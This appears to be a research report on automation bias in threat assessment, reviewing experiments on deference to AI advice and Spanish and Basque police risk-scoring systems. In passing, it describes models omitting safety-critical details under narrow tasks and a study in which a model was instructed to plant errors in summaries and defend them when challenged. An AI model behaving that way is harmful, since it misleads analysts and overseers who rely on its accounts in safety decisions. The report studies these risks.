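The closest evidence comes from experiments in which soldiers, cadets and members of the public identified targets, approved strikes or answered intelligence questions. None of these tasks is threat assessment. Estimates of how often people defer to wrong or worthless advice range from about 8% to 58%, so the design of each experiment matters greatly.

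### How reliance turns into error

An analyst with forty files to assess in one afternoon cannot check everything, and checking a tool that is usually right can seem like a poor use of time. In 2010, the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide their limited attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their analysis shows that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under mental load.

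The score then works as an anchor, a first figure that pulls later estimates towards it. An analyst who opens a file marked 85 starts high and adjusts downwards, often by too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. It lists anchoring on the first suggestion and favouring information that fits an existing belief as common shortcuts.

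Anchoring also affects what the analyst looks for. Someone who already thinks a man is dangerous tends to read his ambiguous posts as threats, and has less reason to call his sister, who could say that he started treatment last month. If the file has a low risk score, such as 12, the analyst may not look for further evidence at all.

Automation bias is stronger when correcting the AI takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* says they were less likely to correct the errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. Correcting a threat score can take several phone calls and a request for court records, which is far more work than the few seconds needed to correct a label.

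People also check a tool less carefully when it has a good track record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because frequent mistakes keep people checking. The more accurate tool can still be the better choice for an agency, although its staff will be less prepared when it fails. For example, if software is wrong in 2% of cases and staff catch a fifth of its errors, 1.6% of cases end in an uncaught error. If it is wrong in 20% of cases and they catch 70% of its errors, the figure is 6%.

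### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

One of the two forms of automation bias is the error of commission, which means following wrong advice. Suppose a man who volunteers for a senator's opponent writes to the senator, "I'm coming for you in November", meaning the election. The software scores the message at 90, and an analyst who accepts the score without question sends two agents to the man's workplace.

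An error of omission means failing to act because no alert came. If software raises no alert about the visitor who said he would arrest a governor, and the analyst therefore assumes the visitor is not a threat, nobody asks him what he is planning.

The man at work can complain, and the agents will probably notice the mistake within minutes. An omission usually goes unnoticed unless there is an attack, and it can happen even in a document that someone reads carefully. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that, when given a narrow task, leave out safety-critical signs they would otherwise report. In medicine, the paper argues, a clinician should not be expected to recover the missing finding alone, because of automation bias. The equivalent in protective work would be a model that is asked to list the threats in a letter, finds none, and does not mention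 that the writer says he has sold his furniture and bought a bus ticket.

People can also lose skill when they work with AI. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. If analysts' skills decline similarly, they will get worse at finding the cases that the software misses.

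False alarms are a common cause of aversion (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). Aversion can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

The same people can trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) write that people often ignore accurate AI advice and rely too much on inaccurate advice. If an agency discourages trust in its software, its staff may therefore follow wrong advice less often but reject valid warnings more often.

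### Knowledge of AI and the aircraft task

The largest security experiment on automation bias is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a guide to aircraft features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten timed rounds of 7 or 10 seconds with parts of the aircraft hidden.

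After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was randomly either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, either well tested or still in testing, and either right or wrong. Some rounds had no advice, and the first answer was final.

Horowitz and Kahn also measured each person's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, familiarity (such as following AI news) and experience with using AI or with programming. They expected beginners to distrust AI, people with a little background to trust it too much, and people with a lot to trust it about the right amount. The table shows their predicted chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice.

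| Type of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve rises and then falls, as they predicted. They compare it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

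These percentages count every change of answer after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The curve therefore measures how readily people changed their answers after AI advice, and someone at the 25% peak may have corrected as many mistakes as they introduced.

The fall on the right-hand side is also less certain than it looks in the table. Horowitz and Kahn's model for the combined measure sets the log-odds of changing an answer at a constant plus 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*², where *x* is the person's AI background on a scale from 0 to 1. This peaks at *x* = 0.42, well above the average score of 0.23. The 16% in the table corresponds to a score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored much above 0.9, where the model gives about 19%, roughly the same as for complete beginners. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the sample included few real experts. The raw averages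 also rise and fall, so the hump is probably real, but the data do not show that experts are less easily moved than beginners.

Confidence in one's own ability mattered about as much. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. This suggests that on a protective team, a new analyst who is unsure of the work will rely on the score more than an experienced one, regardless of what either knows about AI.

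### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the rounds with AI advice among the five easier ones, in which participants could check the advice against the guide.

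| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following wrong advice, given that the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The top and bottom rows of percentages differ because they have different denominators. The 516 cadet trials include trials with correct advice, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. The advice was wrong in about half of the trials, so the cadets' 20 errors are about 8% of the trials in which they could have followed wrong advice. For the public, the figure is about 18%. The predicted rates come from a regression on the 870 wrong-advice trials from both groups, adjusted for practice score, age, sex, and attitudes to and background in AI. The 8.3% and 18.2% are the relevant figures for an agency that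 wants to know how often its staff will accept a bad score.

Even those rates may be too low, because they count a trial as unbiased when someone had already picked the wrong answer and the wrong advice agreed with it. The advice could not have misled that person. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If their first answers in the test were as accurate, wrong advice overturned about 10% of the cadets' correct answers and about 35% of the public's. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

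The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups. But the cadets received correct advice in only about 258 trials, so 229 rejections would mean that they started with a wrong answer and kept it in almost nine out of ten of those trials. That is hard to believe, since they got 77% right in practice. The count seems to include trials in which cadets already had the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The measure is therefore poor evidence that people reject good advice almost half the time, or that cadets and the public are equally averse.

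The difference in automation bias is more robust, but its cause is unclear. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and ChatGPT came out in between. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. The public's score of 52% is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but the regression can't separate the effect of West Point from that of the three years between the tests. Kahn and colleagues think military training and AI education are probably responsible, but say they cannot prove it. Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

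Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), so they paid attention to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI (6.5%) as after advice from a human (6.1%). What experimenters call automation bias may be largely an ordinary readiness to take advice. If so, replacing the software's score with a colleague's opinion in threat assessment would not remove the problem.

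The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something the software did not flag. Participants could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation, and in the rounds without advice, their first answer was final. This is a large gap for protective work, where missing an attacker is the most serious error.

### When nobody learns the right answer

The experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) is closer to threat assessment in one respect, because participants never found out whether they were right. In a simulated drone mission, 135 people saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its own opinion, which was in fact random, and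 they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but after disagreement accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely better than chance. Those who changed their answers had initially been less confident, averaging 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. People who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more likely to change their answers, which suggests that they believed it rather than merely being polite.

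When the robot happened to agree with people, the effect was less obvious. Their confidence rose by an average of 16 points, although the robot's opinion contained no information. In a threat case, an analyst might read a file, form a weak suspicion, see a high score and write "high confidence" in the report. The decision-maker would then see what look like two sources that agree, although the analyst's confidence came partly from the score.

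The 58% figure is probably higher than would occur in an analyst's office. The participants had only a fading memory of a flashed image, with nothing to reread and no one to consult. They were also talking to a lifelike robot that reacted to their choices with speech and gestures. But their situation somewhat resembles the first minutes of triage, when an analyst has only a short message and a score, with no background information.

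### Soldiers who preferred a human source

By contrast, an experiment on Israeli military personnel found no evidence of automation bias, according to Shereshevsky (2026), one of its co-authors, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes the experiment's two tests, which used a detailed replica of a real AI system for recommending targets. The sample was 2,015 people, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. Giving them more detailed information closed this gap.

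This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine. It is weaker evidence against automation bias as defined here, because the study compares two sources of advice with each other, not with the truth. Soldiers could approve too many bad strikes from both sources and still favour the human one. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations.

Other military research also finds distrust. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI and human advisers on ethical decisions, quotes a participant who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the AI reported following it blindly. Simulations described in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* suggest that some users may give a decision aid's output no weight at all. People are poor judges of what influenced them,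 so what participants did is better evidence than their own accounts. Moral advice may also be a special case, because people can easily accept that software is better at matching faces and still refuse to let it decide who should die.

An organisation can also produce over-reliance without any bias in the individual. According to early press reports, Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets from an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the way the system was used reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If a supervisor tells analysts to close every case scored below 30, an analyst who closes a dangerous case scored 28 is following orders, so training in critical thinking will not help.

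### Intelligence analysts and machine-written summaries

In protective work, analysts may be more likely to use AI for summaries and search answers than for verdicts of friend or enemy. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested this kind of use with 29 serving German soldiers on a master's course in intelligence. The soldiers had half an hour to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria from 50 news articles. Fourteen had a language model that could answer questions and summarise articles, and 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts, who took almost four hours on average, set the standard for correct answers.

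The soldiers with AI did better overall, but the gain came from questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the town. There was no significant difference on questions that needed an argument from conflicting sources, and most of a threat assessor's decisions are of this harder kind.

Two of the questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in an American air strike, and the correct answer was none. The AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that looked like an answer. The soldiers using it still outscored the control group on every question but one, so they did worse than the control group on at most one of the trick questions. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the AI group had only 14 people. The AI's failure would matter in a protective case, where an analyst who asks "What weapons does he have?" needs a tool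 that can say when none are mentioned.

Most research on summaries has measured something other than automation bias. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* describes a study in which 18 Google security analysts compared pairs of summaries of real incidents, some written by people and some by a language model, and explained which they preferred. However, a preferred summary can still omit an important fact. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that shoppers were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading a human one. This shows that AI summaries can influence decisions, but a mistaken purchase does far less harm than a mistaken threat assessment can.

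*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) has a more useful design. The researchers instructed a model to plant errors in its summaries and defend them if challenged, then counted how many appeared in users' own answers. One error replaced "particulates" with "cells" in a statement about what sneezing flushes out. An agency could run the same test on its analysts with a closed case, changing "said he had sold his gun" to "said he had a gun".

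*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the text is polished and sounds authoritative. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but it fits the concern that readers can mistake hearsay for fact in a tidy summary.

Analysts can also be too suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 intelligence analysts judged whether images were real or made by AI. A short training course raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points, mostly because they rejected fewer real images. In a threat case, dismissing a genuine photograph of a man outside a judge's house could be as serious as believing a fake one.

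### How far this carries over to threat assessment

The questions about aircraft have known answers, and a participant with the guide can check the AI's advice in seconds. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking a threat score largely means doing the assessment again. An analyst can confirm that a quoted post exists, but can't look up whether its author will attack. People will therefore probably defer to a threat score more readily than cadets deferred to advice about aircraft. However, an investigator with several days can gather new facts, which no participant in these experiments could do.

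Because real threats are rare, the same tool could lead to omission errors at the bottom of the queue and aversion at the top. In the hypothetical agency from the base-rate example, an analyst who relies on low scores will be right 9,490 times out of 9,491, and Lyell and Coiera linked that kind of steady accuracy to uncritical acceptance. Nearly all the flagged people are harmless too, so an analyst who keeps interviewing them may start to dismiss the flags. No experiment described here tests this, since all of them used events that were common enough to study in an afternoon.

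The order of events also differs. In the aircraft and drone experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so their own view was the first anchor. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes credit-rating experiments in which people moved closer to the AI's suggestions with experience, but their own first impressions rarely stopped influencing them. An analyst whose queue is sorted by score sees the software's assessment first and may never form an independent one. Committing to a judgement first is a known way to reduce over-reliance, so the aircraft results probably understate over-reliance when the score comes first.

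Whether acting on a score is an error also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A missed attack is so much worse than an unneeded interview that an analyst who orders an interview because of a high score, knowing it is probably a false alarm, is not showing automation bias. Recommending detention based on the score alone would be automation bias.

Caution may also push protective analysts in the opposite direction from soldiers. In the Israeli experiment, following the machine meant killing someone, and people hesitated most when many civilians might die. In protective work, following a high score usually means an interview or an extra guard, and ignoring it is the frightening choice. The soldiers' aversion to following the machine is therefore a poor guide to how protective staff will treat high scores, which they may well accept too often.

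Fear of missing an attack should also make analysts doubt low scores, but only if something brings those cases to their attention. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. The *International AI Safety Report* says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the decision. An analyst who overrides a score of 90 signs that decision, but there may be no decision to sign when a case scored at 12 stays at the bottom of the queue.

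## What happened when police relied on automated risk scores?

No published field study appears to examine analysts using AI scores to protect public figures. The closest evidence comes from police tools that score the danger to a named person. The largest is VioGén, which Spain uses for women who report violence by a current or former partner. By January 2025, police had used it for 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, according to *Instrucción 1/2025*, an order from the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, the Interior Ministry's security branch.

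VioGén is much simpler than the AI platforms described so far, because it adds up the answers on a form and does not learn from new data. But the officers who use it, like threat analysts, receive a risk level from software and have to decide whether to believe it.

### How VioGén works

The Interior Ministry launched the system in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports her partner, an officer interviews her, looks at any other evidence and fills in a form. The 2019 version had 35 risk indicators, including weapons, jealousy, addiction and whether she had told the man she wanted to leave him. The officer marked each one as present or not present. The software gives each indicator a weight and adds up the weights of those marked present.

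Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form, taken from a developer's doctoral thesis. The table combines these cut-offs with the audit's figures on how cases were distributed in 2021 and how soon police had to reassess them.

| Level | Score on the earlier form | Share of active cases, 2021 | Reassessment due |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk appreciated | up to 9.4 | 45.3% | — |
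| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 41.8% | every 60 days |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 12.0% | every 30 days |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 0.8% | within 7 days |
| Extreme | above 45.3 | 0.02% | within 72 hours |

Police must apply the protective measures assigned to each level, as the ministry's *Datos estadísticos* (2026) confirms for the current system. Women at the lower levels mainly get follow-up calls. At higher levels, police patrol near the woman's home, offer access to a shelter and track the man's movements, and at the extreme level they provide round-the-clock surveillance. The prosecutors and judges who handle the case also receive the risk level.

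Under the 2019 version, officers could raise the level if they thought the software had underestimated the danger, but they could not lower it. They kept the software's level about 95% of the time. Eticas traces that figure to a 2014 thesis, so it describes an early version of the system, although officials were still giving it to reporters ten years later. Such high agreement does not by itself prove automation bias, because officers may have agreed with scores that were right. Individual cases are better evidence of how people used the scores.

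### Three cases

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, a reprint of a 2024 New York Times investigation, describes the case of Lobna Hemid. In January 2022 she reported her husband for beating her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer clicked through VioGén's 35 questions, the system rated her at low risk, and she went home without further protection. According to a police report, she was tired and wanted to end the interview. Police did not interview the neighbours who had heard her screams or the staff at her children's school who had seen signs of trouble.

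A few days later she won a restraining order, which her family and friends say her husband largely ignored. Her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help and learned that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Seven weeks after the first report, her husband stabbed her to death. The score was wrong on the first night, but it did more harm afterwards, when police treated it as a reason not to reassess the danger even though he was openly breaking a court order.

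In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her. Police interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's clean record, and about a month later he killed her. In 2020 her family won a judgment against the state for misjudging the risk. The judge was supposed to check the police assessment independently, but used its result as evidence.

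AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a 2018 case in which a psychologist, Itziar P., gave police recordings of her husband threatening that they would all end up dead. The officer's report rated the risk as low. A judge then refused to stop the man's visits with their two small daughters, partly because of that rating, and seven months later the father killed both girls. VioGén was built to forecast new violence against the woman, so its rating did not measure the danger to the children, which the judge had to consider. The ministry added a warning for children at risk in 2019.

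Journalists found these cases because they ended in killings, so they cannot show how often VioGén fails.

### Killings after a low score

Current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and the Times investigation. VioGén had scored 247 of them. The ministry says the others were not in the system because nobody had reported the abuse to police, so even perfect scoring could not have helped most of the women killed.

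The ministry would not release the risk levels of the 247 women. The Times used a judicial agency's reports, which gave the levels of 98 women who were later killed, and found that 55 of them (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives the figure as 55 of 247, which would be only 22% and wrongly implies that the levels of all 247 are known.

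The ministry objects that some of these killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. VioGén could not have predicted an attack by a man nobody had reported. The delay is a weaker objection, because police are supposed to reassess low-risk women every 60 days while the case is active.

The score appears to have had some predictive value. At the time of the investigation, 83% of the 92,000 active cases were rated negligible or low risk, compared with 56% of the women killed. If the score were unrelated to homicide, those shares should have been about the same. On this crude comparison, which mixes cases from different years, women rated medium risk or above were almost four times as likely to be killed as women rated below it, despite getting more protection. The lower-rated group still accounted for most of the deaths because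 it was so much larger.

### The case for VioGén

Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who helped to develop VioGén, told the Times that investigations used to depend on "the experience of the policeman". A woman attacked late at night might meet a young officer who had never handled such a case, and the form at least requires that officer to ask about strangling, weapons and suicide threats. Francisco Javier Curto, a commander in Seville, said about 20 new cases arrive there every day, far too many for police to protect every woman, so he sees the realistic alternative to VioGén as another way of choosing whom to protect.

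The ministry's main evidence is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. VioGén may well have contributed to this drop, but Spain also changed its laws, courts and victim services over the same period, and there is no comparison group. The figures also cover only attacks that police heard about. If more women now report milder abuse, or if women who felt dismissed the first time don't come back, the rate will fall even if men's behaviour doesn't change.

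VioGén ranks cases moderately well. In a 2017 study by its developers, when one woman was later attacked again and another was not, it ranked the first as higher risk 66% to 80% of the time. But even among women rated at negligible risk, about 8% reported further harm, as did 14% of those rated at low risk, according to the ministry.

Homicide is much harder to predict. The 2019 form added a scale for it that, according to its developers, flags 84% of cases that end in homicide and 40% of other cases. They also report that 19% of the women it flags are killed, which implies that about a tenth of the cases in their study were homicides. The ministry says that about 0.03% of women who report abuse are later killed, so the 19% figure can't apply to ordinary police work. At the ministry's rate, and with the same accuracy, the scale would flag about 40% of all women who report abuse, and roughly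 one in 1,600 of those flagged would be killed.

Ángeles Carmona, who heads the judiciary's observatory on domestic violence, gave AlgorithmWatch an example of VioGén working. The system had rated a man in Seville as likely to attack again, so he had to wear a tracking wristband. Police saw the signal moving fast towards his victim's home and broke in as he was suffocating her with a pillow. The score mattered because it led to the wristband, which gave police new information.

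### What the Eticas audit found

Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, offered to do an internal audit of VioGén for free. The ministry never accepted, so in 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors. They interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, surveyed seven lawyers and analysed public court data on homicides.

In interviews, more than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire, and 35% never learned their risk level. Many had answered it in shock, just after an attack. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. After an officer called another woman a liar, she waited at the station until the next shift so she could report to someone else. The interviews show that answers to a standard questionnaire can depend on who asks the questions and when. Eticas found the women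 through a survivors' network, so the percentages may not apply to all women who report.

The statistical part is weaker because its data did not include the VioGén scores. Eticas studied 126 women who had reported abuse before a partner killed them, and counted 71 of them (56%) as missed by VioGén because they had no protection order. But judges issue those orders. The Times's figure is also 56%, but it counts low scores, so the match is a coincidence.

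Eticas also says that the system gave lower scores to women without children. Its evidence is that 6 of 21 such women had protection orders, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. This again measures judges' decisions rather than the system's scores, and with only 21 women in one group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

The most serious charge in Eticas's audit is that VioGén gives only as many extreme scores as Spain can afford. When the developers set the cut-offs, they wanted few dangerous cases at the bottom level and most grave cases above medium, but they also wanted the number of women at each level to fit the available resources.

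That claim goes too far, since the cut-offs stay fixed until the ministry changes them, and the share of cases rated medium risk or above more than doubled, from 5.8% in 2015 to 12.9% in 2021. Even so, a woman who hears that she is at "low risk" will probably take it as a statement about her safety, when the rating partly reflects how many women the police had the staff to protect.

Eticas rightly criticises the secrecy around VioGén. Most studies of its accuracy come from people who built it or work for the ministry, and López Ossorio, the psychologist who led much of that work, declined to give AlgorithmWatch the current formula. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the system works equally well for immigrants, older women or women in rural areas.

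### VioGén 2

The ministry replaced the system's rules, effective 30 June 2025. Officials called the change a long-planned update, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), another New York Times reprint.

The new version has four levels because the ministry dropped "no risk appreciated". In its order, the ministry admits that the label conflicted with later events, since some women at that level suffered serious attacks. "Low" now means the risk that an average woman in the system would face. This description is more honest, but the change does not by itself give anyone more protection. Nearly half of all active cases were at the abolished level in 2021, and a woman who moves from there to "low" may notice little difference except the name.

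The rules on evidence may matter more. Officers must fill in the form themselves, and only when they have enough verified information. They should try to compare the woman's account with those of the man, witnesses, relatives and the officers who went to the scene, and keep "don't know" answers to a minimum. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad also states that the officer makes the final decision, even if the officer disagrees with the software.

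If police had followed these rules in Hemid's case, they would have tried to speak to her neighbours. But the same order requires officers to finish the assessment before the woman leaves the station, and an officer can hardly do both at two in the morning. Officers can redo the form until they send the case to court, but this only helps if someone has time to do it.

There is little evidence so far on whether the reform has worked. Partners or former partners killed 48 women in 2025, according to the Delegación del Gobierno contra la Violencia de Género's *Principales datos sobre violencia de género. Diciembre 2025* (2025), and 26 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Principales datos sobre violencia de género. Junio 2026* (2026). These totals include women who never went to the police, and they are too small to show a modest improvement.

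The caseload has kept growing, reaching 111,166 active and supervised cases by September 2026 (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*). A month later, Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of the algorithms because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). The national share was 0.85% in 2021, so the reform does not seem to have moved many women into the top levels, though that share alone can't show whether the levels are wrong.

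Bolaños (2026) reported in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that a specialist prosecutor called VioGén 2 a "good" tool, and that the separate units meant to assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist. On 1 December the acting interior minister announced a new police assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). Borraz (2026) reported in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry drew up new risk factors after studying dozens of murders and attempted murders, but that the next government will have to introduce them.

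### A score that goes to every judge

The Basque police use a different scale, the EPV-R, and send its result to the judge in every case of partner violence. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* describes a form with 20 questions worth up to 48 points. More than 24 points means severe risk, more than 18 high and more than 10 medium. One question is whether the man or the woman comes from a non-Western culture, and officers decide for themselves what that covers. As with the older VioGén, officers can raise the result but not lower it. A chief inspector said they normally raise it, but the police don't count how often, so nobody can check the claim.

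Officers need to answer only 12 of the 20 questions on the revised scale. Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2022) report in *Judging the algorithm* that the scale replaces missing answers with averaged scores and that the judge is not told. A result based on 12 answers therefore looks as reliable to the judge as one based on 20.

They also recalculated the accuracy of the original scale from its developers' data on 1,081 men, 269 of whom the police had classed as severely violent. At the recommended cut-off of 10 points, the scale identified 129 of the severe cases and missed 140 (52%). It also wrongly flagged 151 of the other 812 men. A cut-off of 8 would have caught about 46 more severe cases but wrongly flagged roughly 130 more men.

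This is a poor result, especially because the developers had chosen the questions using the same men, which usually makes a tool look better than it is. But it does not show that Basque courts now miss half of all dangerous men, because the original scale had a maximum of 20 points, and a cut-off of 10 out of 20 is not equivalent to 10 out of 48. The test also covered past violence, not future violence.

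García Marcos, one of the three authors, was an examining judge in the Basque Country for 14 years. In one case, a man watched his former wife's home from a bench and rang her bell at night, until she and her daughter needed mental health treatment. He had not used a weapon or hit her, and the scale rated the risk as low. García Marcos judged it high and granted a protection order. He tried repeatedly to find out what the score was based on but could not, and he noted that a defence lawyer could cite the low rating against him. Judges sometimes have only an hour to decide, and a less experienced one might well have accepted the score.

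The police defend the scale by saying that no woman under their protection has been murdered since 2011. Twenty women were murdered in the region between 2011 and 2020, and the public data don't show how many were under protection. If a low score meant a woman got little or no protection, her death might not count against the claim.

Low risk scores can also affect sentencing. Valdivia and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Stevenson and Doleac of a tool used in Virginia to predict repeat sexual offences. Sentences for rape fell after courts began using it, apparently because judges felt more comfortable being lenient when a second assessment put the offender in the lowest risk category.

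### Chicago's list of likely offenders and victims

Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored people's risk of involvement in gun violence. In a 2013 pilot, the police department sent local commanders the names of the 426 people the software ranked as highest risk, so that officers could intervene early. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared those 426 people with similar people who were not on the list.

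People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. The list was meant partly to protect the people on it, but commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, so police relied on methods they already knew. The department stopped using the programme in 2019.

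### What carries over to protective work

Scores become harder to question when an agency ties them to fixed responses. Sanz Gallardo argues that a VioGén level is in effect a hidden decision because it comes with a package of measures. An officer who disagrees with the level has to justify using more staff, whereas agreeing takes only a click. A protective agency that closed every case below a threshold would have the same problem. Chicago had the opposite problem, a score with no set response, so removing the link between score and response is not enough unless someone decides what the score is for.

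A low risk score can also result from missing information. VioGén adds up the risk factors that officers mark as present, so a threat that nobody mentions adds nothing to the total. One woman told the Times that she kept getting low scores because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell the police everything. After she gave a full account with a lawyer's help, her level rose to extreme. In protective work, a man who posts nothing online and whose family nobody has called would probably get a low score for the same reason. The EPV-R's averaging avoids treating a blank as a "no", but the resulting score doesn't show how little the police know.

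Heavy workloads make both problems worse. A Spanish police union said that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. About 2,000 of the 27,000 officers using VioGén in 2021 specialised in gender violence. Eticas cites a 2020 paper which found that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. A protective agency whose caseload grows by 40% in a year should expect its analysts to change fewer scores, even if the scores are no more accurate.

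Other parts of the Spanish experience don't transfer to threats against public figures, and not only because attacks on them are rare. The woman at risk usually knows the man well and can describe his habits, weapons and past violence, whereas a senator may never have heard of the person planning to attack. Each VioGén case also involves one known man and one known woman, but someone planning to attack a public figure may switch targets.

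Mistakes also have different consequences in protective work than in the Spanish system. For a woman in Spain, a low score can mean that she gets no protection, but a president has guards regardless of how the software scores a particular letter-writer. A high score in Spain mostly takes up police time, although the man may also be put under surveillance. In protective work, it can lead to someone being interviewed at work or committed to hospital. Letting officers raise a score but never lower it is a sensible precaution when the main result is extra patrols. If a protective agency copied that rule, an analyst who had met a harmless man and understood his letters would be unable to lower a score that the software had set too high.

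## What must an analyst's review contain to catch errors?

Being allowed to change a score helps only if the analyst can discover that it is wrong, and an analyst who only reads a summary and presses "confirm" will rarely do so. A proper review takes several steps, and no published experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence in protective work. The evidence comes instead from mock trials, medicine, crisis lines and tests of how people check AI-written text. This evidence is good for some steps and almost absent for others.

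### An invented case

Neil Garrity, a fictional electrician, lost his licence after a state inspection. Over four months he has sent the governor six emails about it, each angrier than the last. The agency's AI platform finds social media posts under his name and scores him at 87 out of 100. Analysts see only files that score above 60. According to the platform's summary, Garrity owns a rifle, has written that somebody should shoot the governor, and plans to confront the governor when the legislature opens on Thursday.

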